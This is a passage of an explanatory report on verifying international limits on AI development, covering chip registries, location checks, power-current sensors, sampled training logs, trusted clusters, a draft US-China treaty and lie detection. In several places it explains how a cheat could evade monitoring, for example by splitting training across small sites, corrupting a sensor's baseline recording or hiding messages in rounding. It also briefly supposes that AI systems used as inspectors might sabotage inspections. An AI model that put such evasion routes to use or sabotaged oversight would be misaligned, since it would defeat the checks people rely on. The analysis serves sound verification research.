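Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts of power, enough for about 10,000 chips comparable to Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. Their cooling equipment makes them recognisable, because a data centre of this size fits into a building of about 2,000 square metres, and few buildings that small have large cooling towers. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling units as a hospital or supermarket. A site with 100 chips fits inside a 12-metre container and has no distinctive appearance.

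The 10-megawatt limit comes from one researcher's test of image-recognition software. In a small sample, the software found every data centre above that size and missed every smaller one, but the test did not involve anyone trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledged that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, but they could not rule out deliberately concealed sites with between 10,000 and 100,000 chips.

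Other methods also have gaps. An electricity company would notice a new 10-megawatt customer, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also use large amounts of power around the clock, and a cheat could generate its own power. Sensors that pick up vibration from cooling fans might reveal an underground site, but only if someone already suspected the site and could place the sensors nearby.

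### Why smaller violations are harder to find

Koopmanschap and Barten argued that the search for hidden sites would be the first part of enforcement to fail as violations came to need less computing power. An inspector can monitor a declared chip whether it belongs to a group of 100 or 100,000, and chip factories remain few and large. But as a hidden site shrinks, it becomes harder to distinguish from ordinary buildings, and more buildings could house it.

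A strict limit on AI training may be harder to enforce than a loose one, because smaller sites can break it. Koopmanschap and Barten compared four plans that would ban training runs above a fixed number of calculations, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. If an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, a site with 10,000 of them, about the smallest that satellites reliably detect, would need almost eight years to reach 10²⁷ but only a month to reach 10²⁵. A container with 100 chips could reach 10²⁴ in less than ten months. The strictest plan would also monitor any group of more than 16 H100s, and a group just over that size is far too small for a satellite to find.

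These numbers will get worse for inspectors. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) reported that the number of calculations chips perform per unit of electricity was growing about 1.6-fold each year. At that rate, a job that needs 10 megawatts today would need only 1 megawatt in about five years. Better algorithms would shorten that time by reducing the calculations needed for the same result.

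A cheat could also divide the work among several sites. Scher and Thiergart imagined a training run on 100,000 chips spread across 20 sites, each with 5,000 chips and drawing about 6 megawatts. They thought a government could easily afford this even if it made the project 30% more expensive. Inspectors would then have to look for many sites below the satellite limit instead of one far above it, so Scher and Thiergart recommended tracking chips from the factory onwards rather than relying on finding secret data centres. Tracking does little about chips sold before it starts, so each year of delay adds to the stock that someone might hide.

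### Could anyone verify a ban on AI research?

A ban on research would be harder to check than a limit on large training runs. AI improves through better algorithms as well as more chips, so a treaty that restricted only chips would allow some progress to continue. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cited a study of the algorithmic innovations behind the large language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of them with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. Scher knew of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small.

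Small experiments are not always enough, however, because many ideas that work on a few chips fail in larger systems. A secret group would eventually need bigger computers to test its discoveries. If inspectors already monitored the largest data centres, they could check the training code there for unfamiliar methods. This would stop the group from using its discoveries on those computers, but not at a large secret site of its own.

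The number of people who could do the work is also limited. Scher put it in the tens of thousands. He guessed that a criminal ban would cut the total effort on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, but called this estimate speculative. A government running its own secret project would not prosecute the people working on it, so the ban would deter companies and academics most.

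Scher listed 28 ways to check or support a ban, and thought whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work would probably be the most effective against secret projects. Governments could reward informants, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does by paying them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects. They could also offer informants' families asylum. Inspectors might gain the right to search a suspected site at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members that right, but none has used it. Scher warned that governments could misuse some of these measures for political repression.

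Whistleblowing works because secret projects employ people. AI companies are trying to automate their own research, and Scher expected AI systems to do much or perhaps all of it by the time any such agreement took effect. A secret project would then need chips but hardly any human experts, so far fewer people could report it. Closely monitoring AI systems would raise fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring scientists, but inspectors would have to find the systems first. Scher concluded that secret data centres were the hardest problem, and he was unsure how easily countries could verify a ban.

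### What if the cheat also has advanced AI?

Present-day proposals assume that human experts do most of the hiding and searching, but in Bostrom's treaty both sides would have superintelligent help. In an appendix to their report, Scher and Thiergart asked whether highly capable AI would make verification useless, and expected many of the methods they had described to fail.

They gave several reasons. Security experts currently design data centre defences to withstand operations with the strength of about 1,000 people and a budget of up to $1 billion. With advanced AI, an operation might have the equivalent of 100,000 experts. AI systems might break the encryption that protects inspection equipment, and hardware built into chips is slow to replace once someone finds a weakness. A superintelligent system might invent a new way to make advanced chips, in which case watching today's factories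 would not be enough. If inspectors relied on AI systems with goals of their own, those systems might sabotage the inspections.

AI could help the inspectors too, since automated researchers could look for weaknesses and improve some of the checks. But Scher and Thiergart thought it was probably futile to design a system now that would withstand superintelligence. This weakens present-day plans more than Bostrom's argument, because he expected superintelligent parties, rather than today's researchers, to design the inspections.

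Inspectors might also have more computing power than the cheat. If governments had declared 19 million chips and a cheat had hidden one million, governments could match the cheat's computing power by using just over 5% of their chips for the search. More chips would help inspectors analyse evidence, but a well-hidden project might leave very little to analyse.

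## Can inspectors check AI chips and data centres without taking secrets?

When a government declares its AI chips, inspectors know where the chips are but not what they are doing. A data centre training a model to design weapons may look just like one answering customers' questions. Inspectors could find out by reading everything on the machines, but they would then leave with the country's best AI models, and anyone with enough chips can run a copy. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to establish a few facts, such as how much computing went into a training run, without reading anything else on the machines.

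Inspectors could count AI chips today and confirm roughly where they are without learning much else. But nobody has yet shown a way to check what thousands of chips are computing that would keep a government's models secret and still work if that government tried hard to cheat.

### Why inspect chips?

Chips are physical objects that inspectors could count, unlike data and algorithms, which anyone can copy onto a memory stick. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) surveys 20 ways of using hardware to govern AI and gives three reasons for starting with hardware. Large training runs need buildings and electricity that outsiders can detect, governments can stop companies from selling chips, and the number of calculations in a training run is a rough measure of how capable the model will be. Few companies can make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could also count them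 at the factory.

This reasoning holds only while the most capable models need large training runs. Ansari cites an estimate that the computing power used in the largest runs doubled about every six months and grew 350 million-fold in 13 years. But as algorithms improve, a computing limit that covers every dangerous model this year may miss some in a few years.

Counting chips also does not show what they are used for, since the same hardware can run a harmless model or a dangerous one. Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem with centrifuges, which can enrich uranium for a power station or, if they run for longer in a different arrangement, for a bomb. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows centrifuges and relies on inspectors to check how countries use them.

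### The proposal of 2023

The comparison with centrifuges comes from *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), the starting point for much of the later work. (Chinchilla is a language model.) Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, wanted a government to be able to prove, without showing anyone its models or data, that it had not carried out a forbidden training run. His plan has three parts.

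At random moments, a chip's built-in software would copy the model weights (the numbers a model learns during training) held in the chip's memory. The owner would keep the copy, and the chip would store a hash of it, which is a short code computed from the file. Even a slight change to the file changes the hash, and nobody can work out the file from the hash. The timing has to be random because an owner who knew it could swap in harmless weights just beforehand.

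The owner would also keep a transcript of every training run, containing the data in order, the settings and a series of saved weights. When inspectors found a hash on a chip, they would ask for the transcript of the run that produced it and test whether the transcript was genuine. Training is a long chain of calculations, so a particular set of weights almost certainly came from one particular run.

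Finally, governments would keep a directory of who owns each chip, so that inspectors could choose chips at random and an owner could not quietly leave some out.

Inspectors would not need to check every chip, because one chip from a forbidden run is enough to expose it. Shavit assumed that each chip saves its weights once every ten days on average, so a chip used in a run for a month has a 95% chance of holding at least one record. If a company owned 100,000 H100s, inspectors who wanted a 90% chance of catching a violation would need to check only 60 chips a year for a run of about 1.3 × 10²⁶ calculations. For a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, they would need to check about 24,300, because so few of the company's chips would have taken part.

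Shavit also estimated how many inspectors the whole world would need. If there were 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a limit of about 10²⁵ calculations, inspectors would have to check roughly 232,000 chips a year. That would take 232 people if each checked 1,000 chips a year, compared with the 280 inspectors the IAEA had in 2021. A limit of 10²⁴ would take about ten times as many people, so a strict treaty would need far more inspectors than the IAEA had.

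Shavit listed gaps in his own plan. Companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the security features the plan needed. AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and he knew of no simple way for a chip's software to distinguish that work from AI training. Some chips would have to be exempt, and the guarantee would cover only the rest.

### Registering chips and confirming where they are

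Later plans still include Shavit's directory. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements, and seven included a registry of chip locations. Each chip would get an identity number at the factory, and if it disappeared, its last holder would have to explain why.

Records are easy to forge, so somebody has to check them against the chips. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, examined ways to do this under American export controls, which already limit where companies may send advanced chips. They rated data-centre visits as the best-established method and highly effective, but costly and intrusive. Inspectors can also be deceived. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Under the alleged scheme, dummies with copied labels and serial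 numbers replaced the missing servers, and one of the men posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald advised inspectors to check that the machines work.

Inspectors could also pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to deliver those chips to a nearby embassy or consulate. An owner who has smuggled the chips abroad would struggle to get them back in time. Data centres already replace faulty chips, so the requests would disrupt them very little, and no inspector would have to enter the building. But the method shows only that the chip was in the country, and a cheat might move its serial number to another chip.

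Inspectors could check a chip's location over the internet, without a visit. A server at a known place sends the chip an unpredictable message, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 5 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 1,000 km there and back, so the chip is at most 500 km from the server. It is usually nearer, because cables bend and the chip needs some time to answer.

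For a server in Singapore, a circle of 500 km includes Kuala Lumpur and part of Sumatra but no part of China. The inspectors would know that the chip had not gone to China without learning which building it was in. A government that fears an attack would find that easier to accept.

An owner can easily delay a reply but cannot make a signal travel faster than light. The limit of 500 km therefore holds for ordinary fibre, and a signal sent through the air, which travels about 50% faster, would raise it only to 750 km. To locate a chip more precisely, inspectors have to assume that messages travel at normal internet speeds, and an owner with a private high-speed line could then make a distant chip seem close. An attacker might also take control of the server. Scher and Thiergart considered theft of the chip's secret key the main danger, because another machine near the server could then answer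 in the chip's place.

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million to develop and the servers would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. Engineers have built a simple version for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own. In March 2026, the Foreign Affairs Committee of the US House of Representatives unanimously approved the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require some form of location check on exported AI chips. *The Closing Window* (2026) called for a stricter rule, under which new chips would stop working unless they regularly confirmed their location. It also recommended that governments limit direct sales to small buyers, who could rent computing power over the internet instead. The chips would then stay in a few large data centres that inspectors can monitor.

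### Devices inside the chip and devices attached to it

A chip can be where its owner declared it and still be doing forbidden work. Shavit relied on the chip itself to record what it did, so inspectors must trust whoever designed and made it. Chinese and American officials would each have reason to suspect a hidden back door in the other country's chips.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) made the largest extension of his plan in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper by researchers at the American research institute RAND and elsewhere. After reviewing earlier proposals and interviewing 18 experts, they described six layers of verification, which are largely separate ways to check whether a country is complying with rules on AI projects that use thousands of chips for months.

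One layer uses security features built into the chips, as Shavit proposed. Two use devices attached from outside: network taps, which copy data passing between chips, and sensors, which measure physical quantities such as electric current. The other three depend on people, through whistleblower protections and rewards, staff interviews, and ordinary intelligence work.

Features inside a chip could provide the most exact record of its work, and some chips already have basic versions to protect customers' data. But Baker and colleagues pointed to severe security problems, and owners might have to replace chips that are not secure enough. Attached devices avoid some of these difficulties because both sides can examine them beforehand and some versions would fit chips already sold. The strongest network taps would still need new hardware around the chip.

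To go undetected, a cheat must get past all six layers. If three layers each have a 70% chance of detecting a violation, and their failures are independent, all three would miss it 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of the time. Together they would catch it about 97% of the time, just above the 96% that a treaty on a decisive weapon needed in the earlier example.

The layers may be less independent than assumed. Inspectors would have to compare the data from both network taps and sensors with the owner's declarations, and Baker and colleagues expected them to use specially secured computers for both. Anyone who corrupted those computers could defeat both layers at once.

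### Testing the attached devices

Researchers have begun to design and test some of these devices. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposed putting a gateway between a data centre and the outside world to hash all traffic and record the time. Later, the owner would have to show that the declared work accounts for all the recorded traffic. Inspectors would hold only the hashes until then, so they would not see customers' questions or the models' answers. The method cannot find other data centres or determine whether the declared work obeys the rules.

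In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used a coil to measure the current flowing into a GPU, the kind of chip that does most AI work. He recorded 23.4 hours of training, inference (running a finished model) and idle time. His software learned the current pattern of the declared work and raised an alarm when the current no longer matched it. It did not need examples of forbidden work, which is helpful because inspectors cannot know in advance how someone will cheat. When Kimpson alternated declared inference with hidden training, the software detected all 188 episodes of training, typically within three seconds.

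The software also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One alarm is too little evidence for a reliable rate, but at that rate a data centre with 10,000 chips, each with its own sensor, would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. Inspectors would have to combine readings from many chips or ignore short alarms, and a patient cheat might exploit either.

A more serious weakness is that the software must first learn from a recording of honest work. If the operator secretly runs training during the recording, the software may later treat training as normal and raise no alarm. Inspectors would therefore need close control of the data centre at the start, even if they could watch from a distance afterwards.

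Small errors matter because even a small share of a large data centre is a lot of computing power. Baker and colleagues recommended adding up all the work that an owner's chips did and checking that no large amount of chip time is unaccounted for. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 H100s, which provide 240,000 chip-hours a day, and the inspectors' measurements could be wrong by 4%. The owner could then hide 9,600 chip-hours a day. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, the hidden work would reach 10²⁴ calculations in about 72 days. The same error would matter little under a limit of 10²⁶ calculations, which the hidden work would take almost 20 years to reach.

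Scher and Thiergart suggested a way to check a data centre without looking at the work its chips are doing. Chips that train a large model together must constantly exchange huge amounts of data, while a chatbot's answers are short pieces of text. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and only a very slow one to the outside. The groups could still serve customers but could not easily join a large training run. Inspectors would have to check the cables and keep monitoring them, but would not need to read any code. This works less well for small training runs, which may fit inside one group.

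### Checking a sample of the work

An owner could submit a false log that lists only permitted work. Inspectors could test the log most directly by repeating the work and comparing the results, but repeating all of it would take as much computing power as the original. Shavit therefore proposed checking only randomly chosen segments, each running from one saved set of weights to the next.

Suppose 5% of the segments in a log are false. If inspectors check 50 segments at random, the chance that all 50 are genuine is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, so they will find at least one false segment about 92% of the time. Checking 63 segments would raise that to 96%. These figures are almost the same for a log of a million segments as for one of a few thousand.

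Sampling is much less likely to catch small lies. If only 1% of the segments are false, inspectors making 50 checks would find one about 39% of the time, and they would need about 255 checks to reach 92%. The example also assumes that a check always recognises a false segment. If a forger could fool one check in five, the chance of finding a false segment with 50 checks would fall from 92% to 87%.

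A training transcript could be forged because repeating a training run does not give exactly the same result. AI chips round off numbers, and small differences in the rounding build up. Inspectors using Shavit's method would have to accept a result that was close enough, and a forger could exploit that tolerance. Shavit built on proof-of-learning, which lets a developer prove that it trained a model, but other researchers had already found ways to fool it. His problem was harder, since a government might spend more on forging a transcript than on the original training run.

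Shavit suggested some defences against forgery. Owners could commit to their data and settings before training starts, when they do not yet know which weights the chips will record. They could also start every run from random weights produced by a public formula, which would stop them from declaring one long run as several short ones. Inspectors could keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does. Shavit did not prove that these defences make forgery impossible, and he left that problem open.

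There has been more progress on inference. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reported that modern inference software gives results identical to the last digit when rerun, if the inspector knows certain details of the original run. Inspectors could then treat any difference as suspicious. This also closes a gap in network monitoring, because an operator could otherwise hide a message in tiny changes to a model's answers and blame them on rounding, even if inspectors recorded all the traffic.

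### Repeating the work without revealing it

Repeating a segment of training requires the real weights and data, which the owner wants to protect. Shavit proposed doing this on a trusted cluster, a small group of chips that both sides have examined and that has no connection to the outside world.

The owner first gives the inspectors hashes of the transcript, which commit the owner to one version without revealing it. The inspectors then choose which segments to test. The owner loads the real files into the cluster, which checks that they match the hashes, repeats the chosen segments and compares the results. The cluster can also test whether the training run obeyed the treaty, for example by adding up the calculations or measuring what the finished model can do. The inspectors learn only whether each test succeeded.

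A trusted cluster would work much like the INF Treaty's factory-gate scanner. If it succeeded, it would ease the trade-off between openness and security that Coe and Vaynman describe.

Finding computers that both sides trust is difficult. The owner must be sure that the cluster has no hidden transmitter or memory that could leak the weights. The inspectors must be sure that it will not report a failed test as passed. Scher and Thiergart called such a facility "a tall order", and the chips inside it would have the same suspect origins as the chips under inspection. But the cluster could be small, so experts from both countries could examine it far more thoroughly than they could examine a million working chips.

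Even a perfect cluster would not protect every secret. Inspectors would still learn how many chips a country has and roughly how heavily it uses them. If they visited the data centres, they might also learn how to attack those sites. A government might accept this exposure at commercial sites but refuse it at military ones, where a violation would matter most.

### What could inspectors use now?

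Two surveys from 2026 rated how ready these methods are. Avellar and Grunewald considered only those that could be working within about a year. Ansari included longer-term ideas and placed them on a scale from deployable now to speculative.

| Method | Readiness in 2026 | What could defeat it | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to count chips | Established | Dummy machines, false identities | Avellar and Grunewald |
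| Inspection by live video | Relatively established | Staged or AI-generated video | Avellar and Grunewald |
| Random requests to return chips | New, possible in about a year | Swapped serial numbers | Avellar and Grunewald |
| Location from reply times | New, possible in about a year | Private fast lines, hijacked servers | Avellar and Grunewald |
| Cloud companies' billing records | Deployable now | Use of several companies or of private data centres | Ansari |
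| Electricity use, to spot large sites | Deployable now | Other heavy computing that looks the same | Ansari |
| Software that recognises AI training | Deployable now if the operator cooperates | Work disguised as something else | Ansari |
| Counting calculations inside the chip | Needs research and development | Tampering with the chip or its software | Ansari |

Most of the methods in the table that are ready now can count or locate chips, or give a rough idea of their activity. The exceptions work best with honest operators. For example, software for recognising AI training has reached 95% accuracy, but Ansari found no systematic test against people trying to fool it. Avellar and Grunewald's high ratings also need some caution, because the two had smugglers and dishonest companies in mind, not a government that could use its intelligence services to cheat.

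Ansari concluded that the methods a treaty would need most are also the least mature. These include counting calculations on the chip, cryptographic proof of what a training run did, and limits built into the hardware. He cited an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such features, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. If the companies started at the end of 2026, the chips would come into wide use between about 2032 and the end of 2034. In the meantime, more companies may learn to make advanced chips, which would make it harder to get secure features into all such chips.

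No chip can resist every attack by a state that has it in a laboratory. Ansari argued that treaties need only tamper-evident chips, which show signs of interference, and so don't have to wait for tamper-proof ones. Nuclear inspectors similarly use breakable seals that nobody can easily replace unnoticed. This approach is sensible if the cheat mainly wants to avoid getting caught, but it doesn't help if the forbidden project can finish before the next inspection.

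Scher and Thiergart also thought most of the methods they studied needed years of development, but noted that inspectors can often make up for missing technology with physical access. They could count the chips themselves, install cameras and stay in the building. This would make an early agreement possible, but it would require the kind of intrusion that great powers have usually refused.

### A draft agreement between the United States and China

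In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) combined these checks into a full draft treaty. They proposed that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence until somebody knows how to build it safely, which they thought might take decades. The four researchers are from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with methods like today's.

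The two countries would form an Executive Council, which could later admit other countries, and a technical body would coordinate the restrictions and inspections. Each government could also run its own checks. Scher and colleagues wanted every country to join, because a partial halt would not last long. They estimated that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone, and that someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years if only the two countries stopped.

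The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs free of controls. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train its R1 model, so nobody could legally repeat that training run. Existing models could stay in use. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much computing power a dangerous model needs, and because better algorithms will allow developers to do more with the same amount.

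The coalition would enforce these limits by locating existing chips, tracking new ones from the factory and moving them into monitored data centres. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside these centres. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect many universities and small companies but hardly any individuals. The draft also restricts research that could lead to superintelligence or weaken the inspections.

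Inspectors would have continuous physical access to the data centres at the beginning, and would first establish whether chips were training new models or running existing ones. Meanwhile, the coalition would develop secure features for the chips that would allow more kinds of work with fewer inspections. The plan could therefore start before the 2030s, but it requires the most intrusive inspections at the start, when the two governments trust each other least.

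Scher and colleagues believed that the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today. Koopmanschap and Barten made a similar judgement about declared chips, because if inspectors cannot tell what a data centre is doing, they can have it switched off. This is a sound fallback, but it sacrifices the chips' useful work and does not address undeclared chips.

Scher and colleagues acknowledged that under their draft treaty the world would go without some useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak sensitive information, and authoritarian governments might find ways to abuse the system. They accepted these drawbacks because they thought the alternative was a serious risk of extinction. A government that considers that risk small would probably decide the treaty is not worth the drawbacks. Scher and colleagues also admitted that the political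 will for the treaty does not yet exist, and they described a series of smaller steps that governments could take first.

### How do these plans compare with the book?

Bostrom's lie detection would test what officials intend, while the later plans mostly check machines. A government's intentions can change after inspectors test its officials, but a forbidden training run needs thousands of chips regardless of those intentions. However, checking chips can show only past or present activity. Baker and colleagues still saw a small role for Bostrom's method. They thought better lie detection might help in interviews with staff, but warned that governments could abuse it.

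The timing also differs, since Bostrom's treaty comes after the transition, whereas the draft agreement is meant to keep anyone from reaching that point. Both would give developers more time to make new AI systems safe. But even if the checks worked on chips, that would not show that Bostrom's treaty could work, because many of them might fail against a superintelligent cheat.

The draft agreement would also leave enforcement to people. Its council consists of governments, and Shavit modelled his inspectorate on the IAEA. Human institutions are slower than the enforcer Bostrom imagined and easier to bribe or threaten, but governments know how to build them and can do so without first solving the control problem.

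These plans resemble the book but did not necessarily come from it. Shavit modelled inspection on nuclear treaties and took his method for testing transcripts from computer science, and he did not cite *Superintelligence*. Baker and colleagues adapted their framework from one the IAEA uses. Scher and colleagues started from a different book about superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

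## Could lie detection show that officials mean to keep a treaty?

An inspector who has counted every chip in a country still does not know what its government plans to do. Bostrom proposed that inspectors interview key officials using a machine that could tell whether they were lying (p. 181). The inspectors would confirm that the officials intend to carry out every provision of the treaty and know of no violation, despite having tried hard to find one.

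The duty to look for violations stops officials from passing a lie-detection test by staying ignorant. A defence minister who never asks what happens in a certain laboratory can honestly say that she knows of no violation there, but under Bostrom's protocol she would also have to say honestly that she had checked.

A reliable lie detector might expose fewer secrets than most inspections. The two governments could agree on a few yes-or-no questions, and the inspectors would learn little except whether the answers were true. The INF Treaty's factory-gate scanner was similarly limited in what it revealed. But an inspector who asked an extra question about submarines could learn a lot from the reaction, so each government would want its own representative in the room.

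Bostrom did not explain how the machine would work. In endnote 40 (p. 289), he suggested that lie detection might be more feasible for biological humans and emulations than for AI systems in general, because an AI might have hidden compartments. But an AI built to be transparent might be easier to check than any brain.

### Giving the order and forgetting it

Bostrom then described how a leader could beat the test. She orders her subordinates to start a forbidden project and to hide it from everyone, including her. She then has her memory of the order erased. When the inspectors arrive, she truthfully tells them that she intends to comply and knows of no violation. Bostrom thought that more advanced neurotechnology might well make this possible in human brains, and that it might be even easier in machines.

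His remedy was to test key officials regularly instead of once. Inspectors would ask whether an official intended to evade any treaty that the state had signed or might sign later. Bostrom called a commitment to this testing a "meta-treaty" because it would help to verify all the others. A state could also make the commitment alone, to show future negotiating partners that it was trustworthy.

Regular testing works only if a test happens while the leader still remembers her plan. Suppose she needs three days to make the decision, give the order and have the memory erased, and inspectors test her on randomly chosen days, one in 30 on average. Even with a perfect lie detector, they would catch her about 10% of the time. They would have to test her on two days out of three to reach the 96% that a treaty on a decisive weapon needed in the earlier example. If her preparations took a month, testing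 her on one day in 30 would catch her about 64% of the time, so the scheme works much better against slow plots than quick ones.

Testing cannot uncover a plot that the leader forgot before the first test. She could set up a secret project the week before the meta-treaty begins, forget it, and then pass every test for the rest of her life. Bostrom therefore wanted the commitment to take effect before any party could prepare such a trick. He thought trust could never return once somebody had had an unguarded moment.

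Officials in every government have already had years to plot without being tested, but a leader who hides a weapons programme today still remembers it. Early tests could therefore uncover existing plots if reliable lie detection arrives before reliable memory erasure, though the opportunity may be gone if erasure arrives first. Inspectors would also have to test people who might become ministers before they take office, since a future minister could otherwise plan something and erase her memory of it before her first test.

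### How good is a polygraph?

A polygraph records bodily changes such as heart rate while a person answers questions, and an examiner infers from the chart whether the answers are true. The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviewed the evidence and found that tests about a specific event, such as a theft, can distinguish lies from truth at rates "well above chance, though well below perfection", at least when the subjects have not been trained to beat them.

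The committee thought polygraphs were less accurate for screening employees, because the questions are vaguer and both sides may be unsure what counts as a lie. Asking job applicants about their past to predict their future behaviour is harder still. Bostrom's question about violations resembles employee screening, while his question about intentions, like the screening of job applicants, is about the future. Of the 57 studies the committee used to estimate accuracy, none examined real screening, and only four simulated it.

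The National Academies' review *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2002) gives an example with 10,000 government employees, ten of whom are spies, and assumes a more accurate test than the research supported. If examiners set the test to catch eight of the spies, it also flags 1,598 of the 9,990 loyal employees, or 16%. If they set it to flag only 39 loyal employees, eight of the spies pass. A public statement about the review called both results unacceptable and noted that the example assumes no spy tries to beat the test.

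Suppose inspectors use the sensitive setting on 20 honest officials. The chance that all 20 pass is 0.84²⁰, or about 3%. The chance of at least one false alarm is therefore about 97%, so almost every honest government would appear to be hiding something. The strict setting would reduce the chance of at least one false alarm to about 8%, but it would catch only one liar in five.

Inspectors could do better by counting the alarms. Twenty honest officials would set off about three alarms on average. If five of the 20 were lying about a secret project, the average would be about six. If inspectors accused a government only when at least six officials set off alarms, they would accuse an honest government about 9% of the time and catch the cheating one about 70% of the time. In the earlier payoff example, a 70% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating on an ordinary treaty, though it is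 far below 96%.

This calculation favors the polygraph because it treats each official's result as independent. The National Research Council reported evidence that truthful people may react like liars when others believe they are guilty, so truthful officials from a distrusted country might fail together. The council also warned that people can alter all the bodily signs a polygraph measures, and that spies with a government's help have the most reason to learn how.

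Polygraphs may still deter people who believe they work, and some subjects confess. Scher notes that the CIA and the National Security Agency require polygraph tests for all their personnel, and he suggests that even an unreliable result could prompt further investigation. The committee also accepted that use. However, while doctors can usually follow a weak screening test with a better one, inspectors have no better test for lies and would have to go back to searching buildings and records.

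### Are newer lie detectors better?

*I Told You So!* reports that people without equipment distinguish truth from lies about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Many look for signs such as nervousness or avoiding eye contact, which are poor guides. A review of 158 possible signs of lying found that nearly three-quarters had no connection with it.

Software does better, but its progress seems to have stalled. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, combined the results of 3,653 computer models that look for lies in written or transcribed statements. The models averaged 74% accuracy, close to what researchers achieve by analysing statements by hand. Large language models had brought no improvement. If software with that accuracy were wrong as often about honest people as about liars, it would have a more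 than 99% chance of wrongly flagging at least one of 20 honest officials.

The strongest language models of 2026 might beat that figure, because most of the research is older. But any model needs examples to learn from, and only about one in eight research reports used statements that anyone could check against the facts. Loconte and colleagues also found that models did worse on a new dataset.

Programs that watch faces and listen to voices have the same weakness. *DecepGPT* (2026) reported 88% accuracy on videos of real trials. In separate tests, researchers trained the system on two collections of recordings and tried it on a third, and its accuracy averaged only 60%. *SVC 2025* (2025), which introduced a competition on this problem, called performance across different collections unsatisfactory. Treaty inspectors would always face this problem, since they are unlikely to have many recordings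 of foreign ministers known to be lying about secret weapons.

Brain scanners are used to look for a more direct sign of lying. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen in the brain. Researchers usually assume that the truth comes to mind first and a liar has to suppress it, according to *Advanced neuroimaging and criminal interrogation in lie detection*, so they look for signs of that conflict in the scans. *Integrating Brain Science and Law* notes that studies often report an accuracy of 90% or more, but with willing, fairly relaxed volunteers. *Meta-analytic connectivity modelling of deception-related brain regions* adds that the experimenters usually tell these volunteers to lie and that little depends on whether they succeed. The results may not hold for a minister who has chosen to lie to protect a weapons programme and may have practised for months.

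Other promising results come from very small experiments. *Neurophysiological Approaches to Lie Detection* describes a brain-wave test with a median accuracy of 82%, based on ten people. *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions* criticises a lie detector for video interviews whose high accuracy was based on four people.

Some researchers are more optimistic. *Successful use of the forced choice test for detecting concealment* cites evidence that lie detectors may work about as well in the field as in the laboratory. But these researchers knew of no field study of their own test, which looks for hidden knowledge of an organisation.

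Looking for hidden knowledge may suit inspectors better than looking for lies. In the Concealed Information Test, an examiner shows someone a series of words or pictures and records their reactions to the ones that only a guilty person should recognise. *Influence of Stimulus Layout and Social Presence on Deception-Related Eye Movements* explains that the test was developed partly because strong emotions can make innocent people fail older tests. An inspector could show an official photographs of ten buildings, including a suspected secret data centre.

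The inspector would need to suspect the right building beforehand, so the test could support an investigation but could not find unknown sites. *An EEG Dataset of Neural Signatures in a Competitive Two-Player Game* points out that people can beat the test by concentrating on the irrelevant items, and that innocent people may fail it because they learned the details elsewhere. For example, an innocent official might recognise the building from a newspaper article.

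### Can anyone erase a chosen memory?

Bostrom's counter-move, erasing a chosen memory, is no more ready than the lie detector. Doctors have no proven way to do this in a healthy person while leaving other memories intact. Electroconvulsive therapy, a treatment for severe depression, can destroy memories from the weeks or months around it, but patients cannot choose which ones. Experiments suggest that giving the treatment just after patients recall a story can weaken their memory of that story. The heart drug propranolol may reduce the fear attached to a bad memory, though results have been mixed and people still remember what happened.

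Preventing a memory is easier than erasing one. Some sedatives stop people from forming lasting memories but leave them able to talk for the few hours the drug works. A leader could take one, give the order and remember nothing about it the next day. But she would still remember planning to take the drug, and why, so she would have to forget that decision too to fool a reliable lie detector.

The available methods would also leave evidence, since somebody has to prescribe the drug or give the treatment. Inspectors could ask about gaps in an official's memory and demand to see her medical records. A government could refuse on privacy grounds, but refusing would be harder if it had promised access in the meta-treaty.

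### Asking people to speak up

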